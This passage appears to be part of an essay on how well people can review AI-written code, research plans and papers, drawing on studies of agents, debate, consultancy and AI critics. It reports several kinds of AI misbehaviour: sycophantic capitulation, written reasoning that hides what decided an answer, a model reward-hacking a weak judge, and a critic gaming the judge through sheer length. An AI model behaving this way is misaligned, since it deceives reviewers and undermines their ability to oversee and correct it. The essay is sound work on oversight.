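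METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two standards on a small scale. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent, a language model that can run programs and work through a job in steps. The agent's changes passed the projects' own checks 38 per cent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 changes, including four that had passed, and thought none was fit to merge as it stood. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did its main job incorrectly. The staff guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four.

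METR's staff might have been fussier than the people who run such projects, so METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used real maintainers. (SWE-bench is a widely used set of coding problems, and a PR is a pull request.) Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models without being told who or what had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic checks, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

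METR measured that inconsistency by mixing in 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore reported each model's acceptance rate as a share of that figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would reach half the human standard. Expert verdicts on code are evidently noisy, since nearly a third of the work that had already satisfied a reviewer failed the second time. Some of this must come from the test conditions, because the problems were old and the maintainers couldn't use their normal checking tools. They also rated the human changes as 90 per cent of the way to acceptable on average, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

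The maintainers saw many faults that the automatic checks missed, since a check tests only what its author thought to test. Reading the changes without those tools, they found some that broke other parts of the program and some that did not solve the reported problem. This is evidence for judging work by reading it, and against any simple rule that running it is always a better test. But these readers actively maintained the programs, and they could see what was wrong with a change partly because they had often made such changes themselves.

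METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model in the sample came out in September 2025.

### Papers marked by people who knew the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used readers who knew the material even better. Two groups of researchers had each written a paper for NeurIPS 2026 that was not yet public. One paper was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was designed for. Kirgis and colleagues gave each paper's central question to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The original authors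 then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1. The agents had done the engineering almost unaided, searching the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors', but the agents abandoned them after tests on small or artificial data. One agent allowed itself 42 hours to explore and settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and argued that no useful signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

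The agents could also consult AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the complaints that the experts later made. But it listed them beside numerous minor points, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Petra had similarly spent weeks adjusting her building to fit the contours before Quist changed the problem.

The experts could easily tell from reading the papers that they were bad. But they had spent months on the same question, trying things that failed, and could recognise a premature conclusion because they had taken the work further themselves. Few reviewers are so well prepared. Because none of the papers was good, the study also can't show whether these experts, or the AI reviewers, would have recognised a good one. The NeurIPS experiment of 2014 suggests that recognising good papers is harder than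 recognising bad ones.

The findings also call for caution because the experts knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approach to each question, and helped write the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated one of the two tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures, including experiments too small to support a conclusion. Counting this repeat and two early trials, the study had only five runs, which is a small basis for a general claim.

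### A plan that reads well

An experiment that is too small can look sensible in a written plan. For example, an agent might propose to show that a change in training halves flattery in a model's answers. It would give the model 500 prompts before the change and 500 after, then compare the number of flattering answers. The plan defines flattery, describes the scoring and cites the right papers, and a reviewer likes it.

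Then she puts 40 of the prompts to the unchanged model, reads the answers, and finds one that flatters. At that rate, 500 prompts would produce about 12 flattering answers before the change and, if it works, about 6 after it. Counts like these vary by luck, and the standard error of the gap between them, its typical chance variation, is roughly the square root of their sum:

√(12 + 6) ≈ 4.2.

The expected gap of 6 is only about 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before they accept that a difference is real. Even if the change works as well as the agent hopes, the experiment would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

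Trying the plan on 40 prompts is a move in Schön's sense. The result was surprising and unwelcome to the reviewer, so according to Schön's table of surprises, the plan fails and the assumption behind it, that flattery was common enough to count, needs revising.

She could ask for four times as many prompts, about 2,000 before the change and 2,000 after. That would double the gap to 2.8 standard errors and give the experiment roughly four chances in five of detecting the effect, but it would leave the problem as set. When she reads the one flattering answer, she notices that the user had shown the model a poem and mentioned that it took two years to write. So she reframes the problem, from how often the model flatters to what it does when a user is fishing for praise. If 30 per cent of the answers to such prompts flatter, 500 prompts would give about 150 flattering answers before the change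 and 75 after it, a gap of at least 5 standard errors. Her claim would be narrower, though, since a change that reduces flattery for users who want praise may do nothing for other users.

Her figure of 1 in 40 is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be well under 1 per cent or as high as 13 per cent. At 9 per cent the original plan would have been good enough, and 40 prompts would still produce at most one flattering answer about one time in nine, so she shouldn't reject the plan yet. Another 200 prompts would probably show whether the rate is nearer 2.5 or 9 per cent, since they should produce about 5 flattering answers at the lower rate and about 18 at the higher.

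A careful reader could have asked, without running anything, how common flattery was. The rubrics Goel and colleagues used to train a model on research plans could also include a line about sample size. But a plan can satisfy that line with a confident sentence, and neither the reader nor the grader would know the rate of flattery until somebody ran the prompts.

### The cost of trying things out

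At a studio jury's pace of 15 minutes per plan for each juror, three jurors would spend a combined 150 hours judging 200 plans. The reviewers in Si's study averaged 52.5 minutes per paper, and at that pace the same job would take 525 hours. Carrying out all 200 plans at 103 hours each would take 20,600 hours, or more than ten years of one person's work.

A short trial falls between these extremes. In the same 150 hours, one reviewer could spend 45 minutes on each plan, mostly testing the assumption it most depends on. This would mean giving up the other two reviewers' opinions. Averaging three opinions does cancel some of the readers' quirks, but if reading barely predicts how plans turn out, the average is only a steadier measure of how well a plan reads. The trade is worthwhile only where a quick test exists, as it did for flattery but does not for a plan to follow patients for five years.

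Reviewers who are short of time tend to cut back on every part of a review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a business software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They followed 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer came close to doubling in the tenth month, and each reviewer's load also doubled. Within months, automatic reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without a comment.

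The company reversed no more changes than before and needed no more fixes after merging, so its developers may have lost nothing by reviewing less carefully. But developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a fault, and code that is merely hard to understand can stay in a program for years. The company also gave its staff generous access to AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains in output as an upper bound, not an average.

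AI reviewers have not clearly made it easier to keep up with code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines a survey with interviews of 24 developers who had heavy review loads. The developers found AI review helpful for quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty in keeping up. Overloaded developers may be the most likely to adopt it, in which case the comparison understates its value. Heavy loads can tire reviewers and lead them to skim or skip reviews. StrongDM, a software company, goes further and forbids humans to review the code in the instructions it gives its agents.

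Even people who run AI-written code often test it lightly. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), about 53 per cent of scientific programmers' accounts of their checking mentioned running the code, and 19 per cent mentioned reading it. Only 7.5 per cent mentioned comparing the output with a result they already had. Running the code could mean just seeing whether it finished without an error, a check the 500-prompt flattery experiment would have passed despite its fault. The reviewer learned something from her 40 prompts because she had a number in mind that the result could contradict.

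### Making it cheaper to act

Finished research is easier to try out if its makers share the right materials. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that conferences should ask for evidence reviewers can check, estimates that a reviewer could examine a typical paper's logs and scoring code in less than an hour, and often much less. The estimate assumes a paper with a few main claims and a reviewer who knows the data, and nobody has timed it. Examining these materials still takes far fewer resources than training the models again.

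AI research systems are often released without the records such a check needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of these systems, found that 83 per cent release their code but only 38 per cent release their execution traces (logs of what ran) and seeds (the starting numbers that let someone repeat a run exactly). An agent that produced a number by running its code can leave the same files as one that only wrote plausible code for producing it, and in that case even an expert reviewer cannot tell from the files which agent wrote them.

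Most reviewers don't open the files that accompany a paper. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, including some reviews written by AI. Several said that the AI reviewers had opened the authors' code and found faults in it, and that a human reviewer wouldn't have looked there. One scientist admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long. Another thought an AI reviewer's criticism was correct but hadn't gone through all the code to confirm it.

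In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits a paper into separate claims and looks for evidence on each. When a claim depends on an experiment, the tool can run the paper's code for the reviewer, but it counts the result only if the data, measure and model match those in the claim. It may repair a broken installation but not change the experiment. Its report marks each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and the human reviewer makes the decision on the paper.

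In a test with 36 papers, reviewers using the tool reported 9.4 problems per paper, against 5.6 without it, and spent 74 per cent less time. Yue and colleagues made the tool they were testing, and a person who starts with a list of suspected problems will naturally report more. Their larger test, on 300 papers, is better evidence of accuracy. The tool marked 6.8 per cent of the faulty or doubtful claims as supported, while Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, did so for 15.3 per cent. But the tool also failed to clear more than a fifth of the claims that human annotators thought sound, and someone has to check those.

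Tools like this can make acting much easier when a paper claims a definite result and includes its code. They help less with a plan that nobody has carried out, and they don't assess whether the question was worth asking.

### What the reviewer stops learning

The reviewers who did best in these studies had worked with the material themselves. If researchers, programmers and designers hand more of the making to AI, their successors may not learn to judge work as well. Saharan, Saharan and colleagues make this argument about creative work in *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy*. Drawing on Schön, they say that people develop judgement through the "friction of making", such as when a designer sees from a half-working layout that she had misunderstood something. A generated layout is already finished, so she never makes the small decisions that would have taught her.

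An invented enthusiast replies that earlier tools shaped designers too, and that prompting has its own friction, because a disappointing result makes the user work out what she wanted. An invented sceptic answers that this mostly teaches her to manage the system. Both are probably right some of the time. The reviewer of the flattery plan learned about flattery by typing prompts into a model, which was the material of her study. If she had asked an agent to run the trial and received only "2.5 per cent", she would not have seen the poem that led her to the better question.

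Saharan and colleagues ran no experiment to support their argument, but they cite several. In one from 2024, McGuire and two colleagues found that people were less creative when they revised an AI's draft than when they wrote the piece themselves, unless they treated the work as a joint creation. In another, people who saw an AI's output early fixated on the first plausible idea. These studies measured what people produced, not how well they could judge afterwards, so it remains a reasonable guess that people lose judgement.

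Some designers are trying to restore the friction that AI tools remove. Saharan and colleagues describe a proposal by Van der Burg and others for "Reflective AI", which would slow people down and show them how a system arrives at its output. Kimm and Tan (2025) built a working example for chatbot conversations in *ChatGraPhT*. In an ordinary chat, each exchange pushes the earlier ones off the screen. Their program draws the conversation as a map, so the user can go back to any answer, start a new branch from it, and later merge two branches. One AI assistant continues the conversation, and a second looks over the whole map and suggests patterns or gaps.

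Only Kimm and Tan assessed the program, by using it to discuss how to improve their own design practice. They found that seeing their first question kept them aware of how it had steered the rest of the conversation, and that branching encouraged them to question their purpose. This seems useful for noticing a badly chosen problem. But the map contains only conversation, and a chatbot's reply can't constrain a designer as a fifteen-foot slope does. A map of the conversation that produced the flattery plan might have led the reviewer to ask about the baseline rate, but she would still have needed the 40 prompts to find it.

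## Whether questioning an AI about its work helps the reviewer

Before running any prompts, the reviewer of the flattery plan could have asked the AI that wrote it how often the model flatters people. Studio critics routinely ask a student questions like why the door is at the side, and they judge the design partly by her answer. If an AI could defend its work as informatively as a student can, a reviewer might learn a great deal in ten minutes.

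### Why a student's answer tells a critic something

A good answer is evidence of good work only if people with bad work are less likely to give it. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a student has thought through the entrance in her design. Suppose also that 80 per cent of students who have thought it through can give a convincing reason for it, against 20 per cent of those who haven't. If she gives one, the chance that she has thought it through rises to 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80 per cent.

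Now suppose an AI gives a convincing reason for 95 per cent of its sound plans and 85 per cent of its unsound ones. A convincing reason then raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50 per cent to only 95 ÷ (95 + 85) = 53 per cent, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from it, even though the AI may argue better than the student.

Four features of a studio make a student's answer informative. The critic usually knows more about buildings than she does, so he can tell whether a confidently stated reason is a good one. He has seen many student projects and knows what bluffing tends to sound like. Her teacher has watched this design develop and will notice if today's reason contradicts last week's. She is also accountable for what she says, because if she claims that a beam can carry the roof, she has to draw the beam by next Tuesday and show it to the same teacher.

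Juries only partly meet these conditions. Outside jurors have not watched the design develop, and the student may never have to draw the beam after a final jury.

### The same conversation with an AI author

An AI has often read far more about a subject than its reviewer. The researchers who graded the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues were an exception, because they had spent months on the same questions. A reviewer without that background can't easily tell whether a reason the AI gives is good, so she may judge it by how good it sounds.

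A reviewer's experience of questioning people about their work may mislead her when she questions an AI. A person who can discuss the research on flattery in detail has probably worked on it and knows roughly how many prompts an experiment needs. A language model can discuss the research just as fluently and still propose an experiment that is too small. The reviewer could learn the typical faults of AI plans, but only if she finds out how the plans turned out, and what she learns may soon be out of date because developers replace the models every few months.

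A reviewer could follow the development of an AI's work more closely than a teacher follows a student's, because an agent can leave a log of every file it opened and every experiment it abandoned. If it says that it chose 500 prompts after a small trial, the reviewer can look for the trial in the log. But someone has to save the log and read it. If the reviewer pastes only the plan into a new conversation, the model has no record of how the plan was made, so any reasons it gives are guesses.

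The AI also doesn't have to meet the reviewer again after the conversation ends, so a bluff has no consequences for the model. A laboratory can hold the person who submitted the plan responsible, but that person may understand the plan no better than the reviewer does.

Giving way under criticism is also hard to interpret. A student who drops an idea after one question probably had no strong reason for it, but Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user merely questioned them. Newer models may be steadier. Still, a reviewer who doesn't know how steady her model is can't tell whether it gave way because she found a fault or only because she questioned it. People can do this too, as Webster's students agreed with criticism they hadn't understood.

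### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People often misreport their own reasons. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position when explaining the choice. Quist's account of why he liked the gallery may be no more reliable than theirs.

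Researchers have run similar tests on language models. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Later models may mention such influences more often, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that a model's written reasoning includes what decided its answer.

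Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a reviewer can ignore how the AI reached its claim and question it about things she can check. A check counts as evidence only if it could have exposed a false claim. A clarifying question, such as "What do you mean by flattery?", can help her decide what to check next, but a clear reply doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

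One of their examples is an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. She picks a requirement at random, such as a speaker's free hours, and compares the schedule with fixed records that the AI can't alter. Suppose the schedule breaks ten of 50 requirements. Each check has a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault, so the chance that 14 checks all miss is about 4 per cent (0.8¹⁴). If the schedule breaks only one requirement, that chance rises to about 75 per cent (0.98¹⁴). Random questions are therefore likely to expose work that is wrong in many places but can easily miss a single serious mistake.

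Asking more questions makes the reviewer more likely to reject sound work. In this scheme the organiser rejects the schedule as soon as one check fails. If she misjudges one in 50 sound entries, she will wrongly reject a faultless schedule about a quarter of the time after 14 checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for review lengths that keep both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances rare, given how tired and how expert the reviewer is. Their results are mathematical, and a second AI played the reviewer in their simulations, so they have not measured how often people make these mistakes. The proofs also cover only claims that are definitely true or false, so they don't apply to judgments such as whether an experiment is worth doing.

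### One adviser or two

AI safety researchers have tested conversations with an AI that may be wrong by assigning it an answer to defend. In a setup they call consultancy, a judge questions one AI adviser, which is assigned the wrong answer half the time. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested human judges on questions about science-fiction stories that only their AI advisers could read. Questioning a single adviser helped a good deal. Judges choosing between two answers were right 60 per cent of the time alone, 78 per cent with one adviser and 88 per cent after a debate. But the advisers could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judges had some evidence that an adviser could not invent.

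When Khan and colleagues used AI models as judges, making a single adviser more persuasive lowered the judges' accuracy, but making both debaters more persuasive raised it. In a debate, each side has a reason to bring up what the other left out.

An AI author usually defends a plan it chose itself. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) came closer to this by letting the adviser choose which answer to defend, with weaker AI models as judges. The judges followed the adviser's choice more often when it had no opponent, so they were more likely to accept its mistakes. Whether debate with an opponent did better than asking the judge directly depended on the type of task.

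### How often a wrong adviser wins

In 2025 Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied topics on which people already had opinions. Sixty-eight people judged claims about COVID-19, either questioning one adviser or hearing two debate. Debate raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61 to 60 per cent.

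The details are more worrying than the average. Judges who started with the wrong answer ended up right 75 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, but judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges changed their minds in 133 sessions with an adviser who disagreed with them, and in 71 of these they switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

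A real AI author should be wrong less than half the time, so these figures overstate the danger. For a rough adjustment, suppose a reviewer working alone judges 60 of 100 claims correctly, the AI is right on 75, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she responds to the AI as the judges in the study did, the results are as follows.

| Before the conversation | Claims | Chance she ends up right | Right at the end |
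|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 89.6% | 40.3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 18.9% | 1.9 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 74.7% | 22.4 |
| Only the reviewer right | 15 | 49.3% | 7.4 |
| Total | 100 | | 72.0 |

Questioning the AI raises the reviewer's right answers from 60 to 72, but she would have had 75 if she had accepted everything it claimed. She correctly rejects about 9 of its 25 false claims, but also wrongly rejects about 12 of its 75 true ones. Questioning could still be worthwhile where accepting a false claim does much more harm than rejecting a true one. She would probably trust the AI more if she knew it was usually right, which would bring her results closer to those from accepting every claim.

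In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people with an AI of about this quality. They told 192 participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and chose questions on which it scored 75 per cent. Reading the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it gave participants no overall advantage, though it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants looked up the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

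Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had seemed to show people doing well by cross-examining a model. On factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The extra exchanges may not have caused the errors, because people probably ask more when a question is hard. But the good results may have come partly from a simpler strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

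*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent studies. It used little-known scientific and technological topics and a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as adviser and debater. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy stayed at about half (51 per cent before and 49 after).

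Some of the gain from debate would probably have occurred anyway, because that group happened to start below the 50 per cent expected by chance. With roughly 90 people in the group, 58 per cent is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. The difference between debate and a single adviser is still in the same direction as in the two earlier studies with human judges.

All these experiments used questions with a right answer. Whether a research question matters has no right answer, and nobody has shown that having an AI opponent in a debate helps a reviewer judge it.

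### An AI that argues to win

Developers can also train models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer were correct. This didn't happen when a second player criticised each solution before the judge decided. With the critic, the model's accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed steady, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without it.

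In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to write much longer criticisms, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, although it left the critic less room to explain a subtle fault. A person who asks one AI to find fault with another's plan should expect the same difficulty, since a long list of objections may reflect the critic's tendency to object more than faults in the plan.

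People may be no harder to convince than the judge in that experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations aimed at changing people's minds. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points on average, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than that. In earlier studies the AI had also beaten elite competitive debaters. Canvassers normally talk to people in person or by telephone, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

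An author's skill at persuasion is a problem only if it also works for unsound plans. A reviewer therefore needs to know how much more often the AI convinces people when it is right than when it is wrong. Studies of attitudes don't measure this, because they don't sort the arguments into true and false. In the COVID-19 experiment, the adviser convinced people 75 per cent of the time when it was right and 51 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If it was equally likely to be right or wrong, a reviewer it had convinced could be only about 75 ÷ (75 + 51) = 60 per cent sure that it was right.

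### Knowing a field's language

Reviewers who know less than the author can still learn to talk about the subject. The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among the physicists who search for gravitational waves. He didn't do the physics, but he learned to follow and join in their arguments. He and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a specialism without the ability to practise it. They call the ability to do the work contributory expertise.

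In a test published in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions about the field in writing. Nine specialists then tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins.

This kind of expertise would be very useful to a reviewer of AI plans. She would know which assumptions people in the field dispute, ask the questions they would ask, and recognise an answer that none of them would give. Managers of large scientific projects often rely on it, as do journal reviewers who work in a neighbouring field. But Collins and Evans think people acquire it through long conversation with practitioners. A reviewer who learns the field's language mostly from the AI whose plan she is judging may come to see the AI's assumptions as normal.

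Fluency also can't replace having done the work. A physicist who has run a detector may know that noise will obscure a proposed measurement because she has lost a month to that noise. An outsider can repeat this if a physicist has told her, but is less likely to foresee problems nobody has discussed.

The 2006 test also raises a problem for judging authors by their answers. Nine experts could not tell from written replies who had done the physics and who had only talked about it. Collins's answers were good enough to believe, but the judges would have been wrong to conclude from them that he could run the detector. Likewise, an AI that defends a plan fluently has shown that it can talk about experiments, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the planned experiment will work.

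### AI as a fellow juror

A reviewer could also use an AI to help her judge the work. *CritiqueCrew*, the screen-design critic whose three roles include an engineer, has the best evidence so far. Chen and colleagues measured the quality of the designs as well as the designers' trust in the tool. In each of their two studies, 24 professional designers repaired screens containing about 16 planted faults. In the first study they fixed 9.6 faults on average with the tool and 8.0 with an ordinary checker. In the second they fixed 11.1 with the three roles and 9.9 with one all-round AI expert. Senior designers who didn't know which tool had produced which screens rated the results from the three roles 5.8 out of 7 and the others 5.0.

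These results are encouraging, but in the first study Chen and colleagues had planted faults to match the concerns of the three roles. The tool might do less well on faults that nobody had in mind when writing its instructions. The three-role version also had an extra component that organised the criticisms and pointed out conflicts, so the gain may not come from the roles alone. Professional designers decided which criticisms to follow, and one complained that he didn't care what the engineer thought at that stage.

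There is much less evidence for tools aimed at design students. In Critsly, students put sketches, notes and a statement of their intentions on a shared board, and an AI comments from a perspective they choose, such as looking for risks. Kadir, Salazar Rodriguez and Ali (2026) demonstrate the system in *Critsly* but do not claim that students learn more with it. In *Critsly and StudioCrit*, Kadir (2026) describes a version for architecture that also labels each comment by the kind of thinking it contains.

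No students took part in the StudioCrit tests. Kadir ran three simulated studios, which produced 109 labelled comments, and then a rehearsal with 50 disposable accounts, which produced 56. The software labelled 46 of those 56 as higher-order thinking, but nobody checked the labels against human judgement. The rehearsal showed that 50 accounts could open their boards and that the system kept students out of the teachers' statistics. *fCrit* (Nguyen and Vigliensoni, 2025) also reports no user test of its AI critic for furniture, and in the sample conversation the critic praises nearly everything the designer says about a chair.

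Several roles played by one model are not independent jurors. Instructions to think like an engineer change what the model looks for, which can be as useful as giving one person three checklists. They don't give it an engineer's experience, and if the model is mistaken about something, all three roles are likely to share the mistake. Suppose each critic's error has variance *E* and the errors of any two critics have a correlation of *c*. The average of *k* critics then has an error variance of

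*E* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ *k*).

If the critics' errors are uncorrelated, going from three critics to seven cuts the expected squared error of their average judgment from 0.33*E* to 0.14*E*, where *E* is the expected squared error of a single critic. If the correlation is 0.8, it falls only from 0.87*E* to 0.83*E*.

The AI panels in Carro and colleagues' study behaved much like this. Enlarging the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any voting or discussion rule. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion tended to pull judges towards the majority. With three judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18 per cent of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent.

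Discussion improved panels of seven judges, drawn from five different models, from 58 to 64 per cent. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personas, so they can't be sure which kind of variety helped. They created disagreement by planting false beliefs in some judges, and models whose disagreements arise on their own might behave differently.

The study also put a person on a panel with two AI models that argued for different answers. The person's accuracy rose from 54 to 57 per cent after the discussion, a change that could easily be due to chance.

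*CritiqueCrew* and the student tools all criticise designs by people, whose mistakes may differ from the model's own. When a model reviews a plan that a copy of itself wrote, whatever made the copy overlook how rare flattery is may make the reviewer overlook it too.
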